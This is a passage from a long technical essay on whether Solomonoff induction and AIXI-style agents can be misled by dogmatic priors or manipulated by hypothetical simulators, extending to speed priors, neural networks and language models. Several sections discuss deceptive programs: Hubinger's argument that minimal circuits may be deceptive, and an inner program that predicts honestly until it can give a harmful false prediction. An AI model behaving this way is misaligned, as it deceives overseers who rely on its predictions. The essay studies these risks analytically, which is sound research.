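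Wyeth at first thought that a Solomonoff learner would reject this argument because God, or a universe full of simulators, is an unnecessarily complicated hypothesis. Wyeth now thinks the learner would give the argument more weight than people might, because being inside a robot would be unexpected and would need an explanation.

The comparison is persuasive only if this surprise is a mistake. *Law without law* (2017), an earlier statement of the approach that Müller defends against McQueen, postulates only that Solomonoff induction correctly predicts an observer's future observations, and derives the appearance of an external world from that. If that postulate is true, a Cartesian starting point is not an error. But this doesn't settle whether simulators dominate, because their universe also has simple laws.

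### Deciding to ignore the simulators

Another of Wyeth's readers suspected that the fault lies in how the agent makes decisions, not in what it believes. Simulators have a reason to simulate an agent only if they can influence it, so an agent with a firm policy of ignoring them can be confident that they aren't simulating it. Suppose an agent that would give in to simulators' threats is in a simulation with probability 0.999, while one that would refuse is in a simulation with probability 0. Refusing is then safe however terrible the threat.

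Someone else replied that an agent needs a model of its situation before any decision theory can choose an action, and it gets that model from its prior. To the agent, hypotheses that contain simulators are simply beliefs about the world. Its model might start to predict that most of the available actions lead to disaster, even if the agent never thinks about simulators. The agent would also have to rely on another belief to conclude that someone is manipulating its beliefs.

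This reply is convincing for AIXI, which treats the weight of each environment as fixed by the prior and the data so far, so a policy of refusal can't lower the weight of the simulators' program. A different agent could take the effect of its policy into account, but it would still need to believe that simulators leave refusers alone. If some simulators punish refusers anyway, perhaps to make other threats credible, the agent has to use its prior to estimate how common they are.

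Christiano proposed a different change in his discussion with Kosoy. Simulators may dominate an agent's predictions of its own experiences without dominating the things it cares about. An agent that judges policies by their consequences for those things could use the Solomonoff prior as just a tool. This proposal is close to Matolcsi's advice to weigh the stakes. AIXI can't follow that advice because its reward is one of its percepts, so a reward of 1 in a simulation that takes little compute counts as much as a reward of 1 anywhere else.

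A reader pointed out to Matolcsi that weighing the stakes also requires beliefs about which universes are probable. Matolcsi replied that weighing the stakes at least prevents the easiest kind of manipulation, because adding a million tiny simulations greatly changes the probabilities but hardly affects the expected values. To influence an agent that weighs the stakes, simulators have to offer it something valuable, which Matolcsi regards as a fair deal. But the deal is fair only if the agent gives the simulators' universe the right weight. If its prior is wrong by 10 bits, the agent can still give up far too much in return.

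### Agents that predict their own actions

Two papers from 2025 study agents that also predict their own actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* examines "joint AIXI", which uses one universal distribution for its actions and percepts together. The agent chooses its actions by planning, which is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so its behaviour may match none of them. The paper found hardly any useful guarantees for predictions of the actions, so it treats the actions as if an adversary had chosen them.

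Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by letting both the hypotheses and the agents consult an oracle, so that the hypotheses include universes containing close approximations of the ideal agent. They also measure how much an agent has in common with its surroundings. Let λ be the universe in which policy π acts in environment ν. The similarity of the policy and the environment is

S = log2 [ w(λ) / ( w(π) · w(ν) ) ]

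where w(π) and w(ν) are the total weights of all universes with that policy and with that environment. This is roughly K(π) + K(ν) − K(λ), plus a constant. If the policy takes 300 bits, the environment contains another agent with almost the same program and takes 310, and the two together take 330, the similarity is about 280 bits plus the constant. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for every universal machine, some policies and environments are as similar as one likes.

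These agents can therefore learn about others from their own choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that knows it is playing against its own copy can treat its decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. In the same way, it might treat its refusal to obey simulators as evidence that similar agents refuse, and that few simulators bother trying to control them. Meulemans and colleagues get this kind of reasoning from uncertainty about the agent's own policy, so they avoid the unsolved problem of defining what would have happened if a fixed program had produced a different output.

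But the same kind of reasoning can make an agent more obedient. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs make that policy the agent's best response. For example, the agent may believe that departing from the policy is strong evidence that it lives in a universe with little reward, even if departing causes no harm. If departing would make the agent 99 per cent sure that it will get no reward, then departing is worth at most 1 per cent of the maximum reward. An agent could likewise take its disobedience as evidence that it is in a simulation whose makers punish disobedience.

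This work also doesn't remove the bias that Kosoy and Wyeth describe. A hypothesis in this framework is a probability distribution over one agent's actions and percepts. A program that simulates a physical world still needs an output rule to pick out that agent, so its description must still include the location of the camera. The shorter description for similar agents doesn't favour the direct program either, because a simulated copy of our world contains the same agents. Kosoy's own proposal, infra-Bayesian physicalism, is meant to work without output rules.

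### What would decide between the three views

More data from the camera can't settle which of these views is right, but evidence about the laws of physics might. Kosoy imagines that metacosmology explains the exact value of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, as one that simulators like to simulate. If it correctly predicted ten digits that every other theory left open, this would favour the simulator hypothesis by about 33 bits. Even the learner that only has to explain what the world is like would then put that hypothesis 23 bits ahead. Kosoy accepts that belief in simulators would be reasonable in such a case. The dispute is about whether an observer's own position in the world can count as evidence in the same way.

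One could test Kosoy's diagnosis mathematically by calculating how much weight a learner gives to simulators if it favours simple hypotheses and reasons well but has no output rules. If simulators still dominate, the Cartesian form of the hypotheses was not the main cause of the belief in them. Kosoy suspects that learners of this kind in the same universe would come to agree, so that the Holy One and the milkmaid would reach the same conclusion about simulators, but has neither proved this nor stated the theorem exactly. Matolcsi's argument would still apply to any learner that estimates where it is by counting copies of itself.

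Wyeth's earlier view is harder to test, since it requires some standard for the correct weights of universes. Matolcsi thinks there is plausibly an objective fact about how real each universe is. If so, a prior can give simulators 10 bits too much weight, and a learner that trusts it is mistaken. A reader of Matolcsi's post suspects that choosing these weights is more like choosing one's values, and that mathematics makes some choices more natural than others but doesn't determine which to make. On that view, people who reject the learner's belief in simulators disagree with it about how much to care about each universe.

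## Whether either problem reaches learners that can be built

No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior, so anyone who builds a learner has to use a smaller set of hypotheses, limit how long each hypothesis can run, or train a neural network whose prior nobody has written down. The problem of dogmatic priors remains almost unchanged, because a designer can construct one with only a list of environments and the freedom to choose their weights. The argument about simulators is harder to apply to these learners, because its programs have to run long enough for intelligent life to evolve, and a learner with limited computing time can't run them for that long.

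### Dogmatic priors in ordinary mixtures

The punishing twins in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* can keep an agent on the chosen policy in a class of any size, because an agent that follows the policy never tests them. With two bandits and their twins, an agent could apply Bayes' law exactly to all four hypotheses and still never depart from the policy. If the agent simply maximises expected reward, a designer can prevent this only by restricting the weights or excluding the twins.

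In a trained network, the training data determine how much weight each hypothesis gets. Li and Teng describe training in which each sequence comes from a task drawn at random from some distribution. The network with the lowest possible average log loss then makes exactly the same predictions as a Bayesian mixture whose prior is that distribution, so whoever chooses the distribution of training tasks also chooses the prior.

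Suppose arm A gives a reward of 0.2 in every training task. In 99 per cent of the tasks, pulling arm B ends all future reward, and in the other 1 per cent B gives a reward of 0.9. A network that has learned this distribution of tasks perfectly has almost the same dogmatic prior as the earlier bandit agent, so an agent that plans with its predictions also keeps pulling A. If the training data contain no pulls of B, the log loss doesn't constrain the network's predictions about B. Li and Teng study only prediction, so applying their result to an agent is an extrapolation, and the tasks in this example are contrived to cause the failure.

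Li and Teng also prove a bound for learners that face a different mix of tasks than in training. If no task becomes more than C times as common, the average total squared error is at most of order log C + C · η, where η is the network's excess log loss in training. In the example, tasks in which B is safe might go from 1 per cent of the mix to all of it, so C is 100. With η = 0.001, the two terms are about 6.6 and 0.1. This total is small for a predictor, but the agent gets 0.2 instead of 0.9 at every step.

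### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff's approach answer the objection that it depends on the choice of machine by appealing to convergence, and the objection that it is uncomputable by appealing to computable approximations. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that they cannot give both answers.

Convergence depends on the two priors giving probability zero to the same events. Solomonoff priors meet this condition because each is at least a fixed fraction of every other. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then implies that, with probability 1, the largest disagreement between two of them about any future event shrinks to zero. (Neth first rescales the priors so that their probabilities add up properly.)

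Computable approximations need not meet the condition. For any computable prior, Putnam's construction produces a computable sequence in which the prior never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half. The prior must give the whole sequence probability zero, since otherwise its predictions would eventually become accurate. But the sequence depends on the prior, and another prior may well give it positive probability.

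Two simple priors can give predictions that move further apart as more of the same data arrives. Prior A treats every bit as a fair coin toss, and Putnam's construction, with ties going to 0, turns this into the sequence 0000… Prior B gives half its weight to the fair coin and half to the hypothesis that every bit is 0. After 20 zeros, A still gives the next zero a probability of 1/2, while B gives it more than 0.999999. A gives probability 0 to all later bits being 0, while B gives this a probability close to 1.

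Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that covers such cases. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two ending up in maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same data. In the example, B gives this outcome probability 1/2 from the start. The difference between an approximation based on a natural machine and one based on a contrived machine may therefore last forever. Two ways of approximating the same Solomonoff prior can also diverge.

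One could accept only approximations that assign probability zero to the same events. But every computable prior assigns probability zero to some computable sequence, so this restriction would rule out particular computable sequences in advance. That is a substantive assumption about the world, and Solomonoff's prior was supposed to assume only computability. A defender could also reply that they hold the true Solomonoff prior and use the approximations only to work out what it implies. Neth doubts that a person or a machine can hold a prior that it cannot represent or act on.

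The argument treats the approximation as a black box, so it proves only that convergence is not guaranteed. Two carefully designed approximations might agree on all the data anyone will ever collect, but a defender would have to prove this for those particular approximations. Adding more predictors to the mixture doesn't restore the general guarantee. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* points out that every computable predictor can lose by an unlimited margin to a rival that takes about as long to run and confidently predicts the opposite. Adding that rival to the mixture makes the mixture slower, and a new rival can beat it in the same way.

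### Penalising slow programs

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a computable alternative in 2002, the speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant:

S(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x) over all programs p that output x

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to produce x. Doubling the running time reduces a program's weight as much as adding one bit. All the strings that no program can produce within t steps share a total probability of at most 1/t.

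This prior still predicts well on sequences that a program can generate in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. If such a sequence is deterministic, the number of mistakes grows at most with the logarithm of its length, whereas the Solomonoff predictor's mistakes stay below a fixed limit. The speed prior is computable but hardly practical, because the best general method that Filan and colleagues give for calculating it takes doubly exponential time, and they prove that no method takes polynomial time.

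Such a prior penalizes a program by only the logarithm of its running time, so it would not necessarily exclude the simulators, whose program has to run until life evolves, learns physics and studies other universes. A program that takes a trillion times as many steps as another is penalized 40 bits more. In the invented count for the camera, the simulators led the direct program by 180 bits, so their program would have to be more than 10^54 times slower to lose that lead. The direct program is also extremely slow, because it too simulates a whole universe from the beginning.

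A more serious competitor to both is a program that models the camera's surroundings roughly, without following every particle. Suppose simulating a universe takes 2^400 steps (about 10^120) and the rough model takes 2^50 (about 10^15). If the two predict equally well, the rough model has more weight as long as it is less than 350 bits longer than the simulators' program. Filan and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If some program produces the first n symbols within f(n) steps, the share of the weight held by programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) tends to zero as n increases. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* accepts that a speed prior might reduce the simulators' weight, but warns that a universe with very fast simulators could still dominate.

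### Programs of limited length and running time

A stricter option, which also makes the prior computable, is to exclude slow programs altogether. The commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* recommends giving equal weight to every program of exactly N bits and stopping each one after T steps. Shorter descriptions still get more weight if the machine ignores any bits after a complete program. If N is 50, a 30-bit program can be followed by any of 2^20 endings, so it gets 2^20 of the 2^50 equal shares, or 2^(−30) of the weight. If T is a billion, the learner may need about 10^24 steps to run every program once.

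For a learner with limited computation, the usual bound on total log loss still holds relative to any predictor within the same limits, but it guarantees little if none of those predictors does well on the data. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives bounds for such learners and extends them to Bayesian learning on neural networks, including cases where the new data differ in kind from the training data.

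Another commenter objected that such limits usually exclude our own universe, because simulating it takes far too much computation. The remaining programs don't describe the world in the usual scientific sense, so the search may find an efficient learner with a better prior, and that learner might have its own goals. The first commenter replied that scientists also rely on approximations, and that a program that runs another learner should almost never be the shortest way to make a given set of predictions. The objector answered that a moderately complex world can easily take more bits to describe than many kinds of learner do.

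They also disagreed about what the error bound guarantees. The bound allows one harmful false prediction at a chosen moment, as it did with the simulators. Suppose a program with its own goals is 30 bits shorter than the best honest one, and after a billion correct predictions it falsely predicts that a reactor is safe to start. The learner loses about 30 bits, an average of 0.00000003 bits per prediction. The objector offered about $400 for a post explaining how error bounds could rule out such programs.

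A reviewer of Xu's essay argued that enough data should solve the problem, because in the long run no computable predictor does better than the Solomonoff prior, so simulators cannot deviate for long without losing their influence. But the reviewer conceded that nobody can calculate how much data is enough. The guarantee also fails if the learner's predictions affect the world, for instance when a forecast causes the event it predicts.

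Approximation leaves more room for a serious error, because the predictors that Li and Teng study can fail badly after rare histories while barely raising their average loss. If the exact mixture gives a history a probability of 2^(−40), replacing the next thousand predictions with coin tosses adds at most about a billionth of a bit to the average loss. A very low average loss therefore doesn't show that a predictor is reliable after an unusual signal.

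### Fast programs that search for other programs

Christiano had conjectured that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves deception. A program that behaves well only during training has to spend time checking whether training is over, and a program that simply does the task can skip the check. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, who worked on the question at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano, argued against the conjecture in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. The post measures speed by the size of a circuit, a fixed network of logic gates. Its argument has four steps:

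1. Take a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit that performs well works by searching for a good policy and then running it.
2. Suppose that on one of these tasks the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Merge the tasks into a single task that begins by picking one of them at random.
4. The smallest circuit that does well on the merged task is the same circuit as before, so it sometimes runs the deceptive policy.

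The tasks might be to classify images from examples supplied with each task. A circuit that stores a separate policy for every task grows with the number of tasks, while one that learns from the examples stays the same size. If a stored policy takes 1,000 gates and a learning algorithm takes 100,000, learning needs fewer gates once there are more than 100 tasks. The size penalty applies to the whole circuit, and the fastest search may find a policy that wastes time, for instance by checking whether training is over.

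A commenter noticed that the proof never uses the fact that the circuit searches, or any property of deception. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then some single task has a deceptive smallest circuit. The conclusion depends on the first two steps, which are assumptions.

Another commenter doubted the first step, arguing that people use machine learning because they can't write a good policy directly, but the fastest program could still contain one. Hubinger replied that this becomes impractical with enough tasks. For example, a program that has to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve would do better to search downhill than to look up the answer in a vast table. The commenter agreed about the table but still expected a collection of good direct rules to beat a search.

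Hubinger's agent is a policy that the learner finds and runs itself, so the agent doesn't have to guess where in its universe to write. For the same reason, nostalgebraist's objection about simulating the users of an uncomputable prior doesn't apply. But nobody has identified a real task for which both assumptions hold. Hubinger also cautions that the case against simple programs doesn't carry over straightforwardly to actual machine learning systems.

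### The implicit prior of a neural network

A neural network's architecture and training method make some functions more likely than others to come out of training. Researchers call this tendency its implicit prior, although the network contains no explicit list of weighted hypotheses. Christiano argues that this prior may cause a similar problem to the Solomonoff prior's. A broad prior can represent the truth about the world directly, or it can contain a program that works out a better prior and predicts from that. Suppose such a program takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the direct hypothesis but saves 2 bits on every new problem. The savings equal the extra length after 500 problems, and from then on the program has the lower total.

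Christiano sees two dangers in this. An agent with a simple goal may never need to answer the questions on which the network's prior is poor, so bad generalisation may hold back AI systems with human goals more than systems with simple ones. The program may also be predicting well only as a means to some other end, and may stop doing so once nobody can check its predictions. Christiano would prefer to give the original learner a prior so good that no program inside it can do better. He says it is unclear how serious the problem is in practice.

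In the discussion of Xu's essay, Christiano agreed that the malignity of the universal prior is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. He argued that a learner that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is making poor use of its computing power. Kosoy answered that the learner doesn't have to run the simulators, because it can reason about what they would do. She expects the problem to affect speed priors and neural networks too.

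Another objection is that networks learn by gradient descent, which changes their parameters in small steps that reduce the loss, rather than by Bayes' law. *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff* describes this as basically a completely different learning algorithm, because it searches locally. Training may never reach a program that a Bayesian learner would favor. This weakens the argument from the Solomonoff prior, but it isn't evidence of safety, because training might also reach a harmful program that a Bayesian learner would reject.

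There is some evidence that networks favour simple functions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* cites a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that in wide networks, disproportionately many parameter settings compute functions that much narrower networks can also compute. It is still unclear whether this preference extends to all short programs and what it implies for practical training methods. For simulators to influence a network's predictions, the network would have to favour programs that run entire universes, but it does only a limited amount of computation for each prediction.

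### Language models as approximate Solomonoff inductors

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, so their task resembles Solomonoff's. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) presents two theorems about the connection, the first of which concerns training. Arithmetic coding can use a model's predictions to compress a text to about as many bits as the model's total log loss on it. A program made up of the model, a decoder and the compressed text then reproduces the original. The Solomonoff prior includes such programs, so their total weight is a lower bound on the probability that the prior gives to the text. Training lowers the loss, which shortens the compressed text and raises the bound.

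The same reasoning would apply to any compression program, and a lower bound doesn't show how close the model is to the Solomonoff prior. Wan and Mei also leave out the length of the model by building it into the universal machine. On an ordinary machine, the model would count toward the program's length, and a model with 10 billion parameters of 16 bits each can take up to 160 billion bits. The theorem therefore relies on the freedom to choose the universal machine, and critics of universal priors object to that freedom.

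The second theorem states that the model's next-token predictions approximate Solomonoff's. Solomonoff's prediction is a ratio of two probabilities. Wan and Mei replace both with their lower bounds, but lower bounds on the two probabilities don't determine their ratio. If the true probabilities are 0.5 before the next token and 0.4 after it, the ratio is 0.8, while lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.01 would give 0.1. They assume at this step that the approximation holds, so the link to Solomonoff's predictions remains an analogy.

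Their experiment tests a practical suggestion about which worked examples to put in a prompt when asking a model to classify text messages, emotions or news stories. Examples helped more when the model had been less confident about them, particularly with smaller models. The result may be useful, but the experiment doesn't measure how far the model's predictions are from Solomonoff's.

Grau-Moya and colleagues came closer to such a measurement in 2024 by training networks on data from random programs with a time limit. Larger networks predicted better, and large Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could apply what they had learned to other tasks. On one family of random sources, large networks reached the best possible performance. This is good evidence that training can produce something close to a Bayesian mixture on limited classes of data. *Understanding Generalization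 Requires Universal Induction* points out that the training data alone can't explain success on new inputs, because many functions agree on the training data and differ elsewhere.

Other researchers reject or qualify the comparison. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects it in its title. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) finds "no general mathematical equivalence" between Transformers and Solomonoff's predictor, because the predictor averages over programs while a Transformer applies a finite set of learned operations. Solomonoff's convergence theorem therefore doesn't automatically apply to Transformers.

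No experiment has shown either failure in a trained system. In *AIXIjs*, the agent that stays in its corner has a prior that programmers wrote by hand. The experiments with random programs measured how well networks predict, and did not find agents inside them that predict well in order to gain influence. The experiments' time limit would have excluded any program that had to wait for life to evolve.

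## What a rational prior needs besides Bayes' law

A learner can have a dogmatic prior or believe in simulators without breaking any rule of probability. Anyone who finds such a learner unreasonable has to name another rule it breaks, or give up the idea that a learner should have a single prior and update it by Bayes' law. Subjective Bayesians deny that there is any other rule.

### Coherence and nothing more

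Subjective Bayesianism, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, requires a learner's probabilities to be coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability, and requires the learner to update them by Bayes' law. The prior only states the learner's assumptions. A subjectivist can therefore say that the dogmatic agent made an odd assumption about arm B and reasoned from it correctly.

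The philosopher Colin Howson defended this position in 2000 by comparing Bayes' law to deductive logic. If all metals float and iron is a metal, then iron floats. The inference is valid even though the first premise is false. The prior is like the premise, Bayes' law is like the rule of inference, and the updated probabilities are like the conclusion, so a bad conclusion may be the fault of the prior but not of Bayes' law.

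De Canson (2025) argues in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem* that the comparison fails because nobody can justify Bayes' law independently of the prior. One common defence of the law, for example, is that learners expect to be more accurate if they plan to follow it than if they plan to follow any other rule. But they calculate that expectation with their own prior, so the defence gives someone who doubts the prior no reason to follow the law. If de Canson is right, Howson's followers have to give up either Bayes' law or Howson's account of induction. Sterkenburg notes that Howson did not count updating by Bayes' law among the core principles of Bayesianism, while Simon Huttegger, who also defends the conditional view of induction, does.

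Most philosophers now reject the radical form of subjectivism. De Canson argues in *Why Subjectivism?* that the dispute is over which conception of rationality to adopt, not which rules of rationality are true, and that critics cannot easily dismiss the conception that favours subjectivism. Even so, subjectivism gives little help to someone who builds an agent and has to choose its prior. It provides no reason to prefer a prior that leads to exploration over one that doesn't.

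Solomonoff hoped to avoid restrictive assumptions by assuming only that the data come from a computable process. Sterkenburg replies that this is still an assumption about nature, and cites the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature may not share statisticians' computational limits. A defender could aim only to do nearly as well as any method people could actually use. A mixture of all computable predictors achieves this, but it is uncomputable, so people can't use it. Widening the class to everything a program can approximate from below brings the mixture's probabilities back into the class. But the mixture's predictions are ratios of these probabilities, and no program can approximate those ratios from below. Every further widening fails for the same kind of reason.

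The advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor gives little guidance, because for any computable method there is a universal machine on which that method counts as an approximation. The convergence guarantee comes from giving every hypothesis some weight, not from preferring short programs. Sterkenburg thinks researchers do better to find out what their methods assume and where those assumptions fit.

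### Spreading belief evenly

Objective Bayesians want a further rule, and the oldest candidate is to give all possibilities equal probability. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* shows with a small example why this prevents learning. Suppose an unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and someone observes that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0.

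About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, about 15 quintillion for each possible value at 0. A learner that started with equal probabilities for all functions therefore still gives each value a probability of 1/19. The rule "leave the number unchanged" feels better than the others, but nothing so far supports that feeling. The remainder of x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 after division by 19 also fits the data, and this rule takes 0 to 9.

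Past experience with other functions does not help if the learner also considers all sequences of functions equally likely, because the same counting argument applies to whole functions as to single values. A learner with a uniform prior over functions is neither dogmatic nor open to manipulation by simulators, but only because it never learns anything from the data about cases it hasn't seen.

### Giving nothing zero probability

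Many Bayesians who otherwise leave the prior free say it should give every possibility a nonzero probability. For a learner that only predicts, this ensures that its predictions converge to the truth with probability 1, whatever the exact weights, as long as the hypotheses can be listed one by one and include the truth.

Dogmatic priors satisfy the rule, so it doesn't protect an agent from them. In the bandit example, the agent gives a probability of 1/101 to the ordinary mixture, which includes environments where arm B is safe. A stricter rule that set a minimum probability for each environment wouldn't work for AIXI, which has infinitely many environments. With a minimum of one in a million, for example, there could be no more than a million.

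The statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman studied cases where the rule fails even for prediction. These cases involve too many hypotheses to list, so a prior has to give most of them zero probability individually. Statisticians usually require full support instead, meaning that the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of every hypothesis. Freedman showed in 1963 that a learner with such a prior can still become certain of a false hypothesis.

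A simplified example shows how. Someone repeatedly tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and records how many tosses it took. For each whole number k, let T(k) be the hypothesis that the coin is fair but that the count never exceeds k. The larger k is, the closer T(k) comes to the truth. The learner gives T(k) a weight of 2^(−4^k), and gives the remaining weight, about 0.94, to the false hypothesis that the coin lands heads only a quarter of the time. It gives no weight to the truth itself, but every neighbourhood of the truth contains some T(k) and so has positive weight. (One can spread a little more weight over all other distributions to give the prior full support.)

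Suppose the largest of the first 1,000 counts is 10. This eliminates T(1) to T(9), and T(10) has a prior weight of about 2^(−1,000,000). The false hypothesis predicts worse by about 0.4 bits per count, so it has lost only about 400 bits and still has far more weight than T(10). Doubling the number of counts typically raises the largest one by 1. This quadruples the exponent in the prior weight of the best surviving T(k) but only doubles the losses of the false hypothesis, so the gap between their weights keeps growing.

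If the learner had given the truth itself a weight of 2^(−1,000), the truth would have overtaken the false hypothesis after about 2,400 counts. Universal priors have this protection for every hypothesis in their class, but not when the truth is outside it, which matters for learners that have to leave out slow programs. In 1986 Diaconis and Freedman also found failures with less contrived priors, in the common task of estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution whose shape is unknown.

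### The search for a natural machine

If positive weights are not enough, one could require sensible weights, for instance by choosing a natural universal machine. In 2009, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* described identifying such machines as the most important and probably the hardest open problem in the field. It suggested listing properties a good machine should have and proving that some machine has several of them.

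The most ambitious attempt to identify natural machines is Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. It tried to rank universal machines by how hard they are to imitate, on the idea that unnatural machines are harder. For example, take an ordinary universal machine U and a string s of a million random bits. A second machine, V, prints s when its program is 0, and when its program starts with 1 it runs the rest on U. V is also universal, but s has a probability above 1/2 on V and only about 2^(−1,000,000) on U. V needs one extra bit to imitate U, while U needs about a million to imitate V.

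To turn this into weights, Müller considers a random walk between machines. After a machine reads one bit of its program, it processes the rest as some other machine would, so each bit leads from one machine to another. The walk follows only bits that lead to universal machines, and if both 0 and 1 do, a coin toss picks between them. The walk goes from V to U in one step but hardly ever reaches V from U. If it settled into a stationary distribution, spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would be natural weights.

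Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists, using an endless series of universal machines. The i-th machine reads i bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary machine, and otherwise into the next machine in the series. The chance of leaving the series halves at each stage, so a walk that enters at the beginning has about a 29 per cent chance of never leaving. The share of time the walk spends at any particular machine goes to zero.

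Some restricted sets of machines do have stationary distributions. In one example, every machine resets to a fixed machine whenever a particular string appears in its input. The weights then depend on the string and the fixed machine, which somebody still has to choose. Müller attributes the failure to a symmetry. If one set of machines has a stationary distribution, so does the set produced by renaming all the outputs by a computable rule, such as exchanging s with the string 0. For an agent, exchanging "reward 0" with "reward 1" would be such a renaming. Müller concludes that any other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine would leave the same ambiguity. In later work with McQueen, Müller relies only on claims that hold for every machine.

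A simpler rule would require a candidate machine and a reference machine to imitate each other with short interpreters, but it would still admit dogmatic machines for simple policies. It also depends on the reference machine, as Leike and Hutter point out. If someone chose the dogmatic machine as the reference, the ordinary one would be at exactly the same distance from it, with the two directions of imitation swapped. A convincing choice of natural machine would solve the problem of dogmatic priors without changing Bayes' law, but it might not solve the problem of simulators.

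### A prior over machines

A learner could spread its belief over all universal machines instead of choosing one. Young developed this idea in 2026 as Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction. The learner gives every machine a weight, and these weights form a hyperprior, a prior over priors. After each complete sequence, the learner uses Bayes' law to raise the weights of the machines that predicted it well, then uses the new weights for the next sequence.

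The order of the sequences makes no difference, so the method suits a collection of separate documents better than joining them into one long string does. If the machine that generates the data has a weight of 2^(−20) in the hyperprior, the learner's extra loss over the whole collection is less than 20 bits. For 1,000 documents, that is an average of less than 0.02 bits per document.

Young proved that such a learner has an ordinary Solomonoff prior on some universal machine, and that every Solomonoff prior can arise in this way. Using a hyperprior therefore leaves the set of possible priors unchanged, including the bad ones. It does, however, let us describe learning from a data set as a gradual change of machine.

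Suppose the bandit agent's hyperprior contains one ordinary machine and one dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01, and that the ordinary mixture is certain that arm B would give 0.9. The agent tries B if the dogmatic machine has less than about 79 per cent of the weight. If it has more, the agent stays with A, and the weights never change because both machines predict A's rewards equally well. Averaging over machines therefore weakens a dogma if most of the other machines don't share it, but data can't correct a hyperprior that starts out too dogmatic.

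### Tying the machine to what the learner knows

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* replaces absolute simplicity with accessibility. Information is accessible to a learner if a short instruction is enough to retrieve it. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but the instruction "Text of Hamlet" is enough for someone who has memorised the play or knows where to find it. The paper uses the term "information vantage point" for everything the learner can already look up.

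Formally, the universal machine gets an extra tape, q, that holds this background information, and every program can read it. If a programming language is stored on q, a program can use it by including a short pointer instead of a full interpreter. The choice of machine therefore matters much less if the background information includes the alternative machines. Rathmanner and Hutter similarly proposed giving a learner all of science first, but their learner had to treat science as the start of the sequence it was predicting.

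The main theorem compares this learner with any rival predictor. Let p be the rival's code and x the data. Then

the learner's extra loss on x ≤ I(p : x | q) + a constant

where I(p : x | q) is roughly the number of bits by which reading p would shorten the description of x for someone who already has q. The constant depends only on the basic machine. Suppose a rival's code contains a million random bits and nothing about the data. The older bound, based on the length of the rival's code, would allow an extra loss of about a million bits, while this one allows hardly any. A rival that contains the answers to 1,000 true-or-false questions could win by up to 1,000 bits, but nobody could have written it without knowing the answers.

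For a learner that only predicts, this is a good reply to the charge that the machine is arbitrary. Its drawbacks are that learners with different information have different priors and that the ideal predictor remains uncomputable. It is a weaker reply for an agent, because programs that describe the dogmatic environment and its opposite, which rewards every departure from the policy, both become shorter when q describes the policy. Someone who supplies the background information could also include a dogmatic machine in q, where a short pointer would select it, and the bound on prediction loss would still hold.

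The vantage point might reduce simulators' influence, although the paper proposes it for other reasons. In the invented count for the camera, the direct program took 900 bits, 500 for the laws of physics and 400 for the camera's location. If q contained both and a 30-bit pointer could find them, the direct program would take about 30 bits. Simulators would still need 70 bits for their output rule and their decision to interfere, even if q supplied everything else. They would lose their advantage because the learner would no longer have to explain how it came to have its background information. But people on a copied planet have the same records, so the vantage point would not favour the original planet over a trillion copies.

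### Hiding the choice of machine

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes another way to weaken simulators, which is to use precise historical data to choose the universal machine. Xu guesses that this would reduce their lead by 20 to 30 bits. In the camera example, their lead would fall from 180 bits to about 150, which is still overwhelming. The precaution would not help against the trillion copies of a planet, because people on an exact copy have the same history and would choose the same machine. The simulators' lead there is only about 40 bits, so the reduction would have mattered more.

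Hiding the machine also doesn't protect against dogmatic priors, because a random choice can still pick a machine that produces one if the list includes such machines. Bayes' law applies as usual once the machine is fixed.

### Taylor's proposals for benign induction

The AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor considers more direct changes in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. In her example, a person spends a year thinking in a sealed room, and a predictor must forecast what the person will write. Simulators have an advantage because of the anthropic update, which Solomonoff's predictor cannot make. A "naturalised" predictor would make it, because it would expect to be inside a physical device that makes predictions.

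This removes the simulators' original advantage but gives them another way to manipulate the predictor. Aliens could build many naturalised predictors, feed them data like the human predictor's, and then send them a manipulative message. Most predictors that receive such data would then belong to aliens, so the human predictor should expect the message. A test for whether a world is "real" might not help, because the aliens could use actual planets with hidden machines on them (Taylor calls these planets "zoos"), as in Wei Dai's thought experiment.

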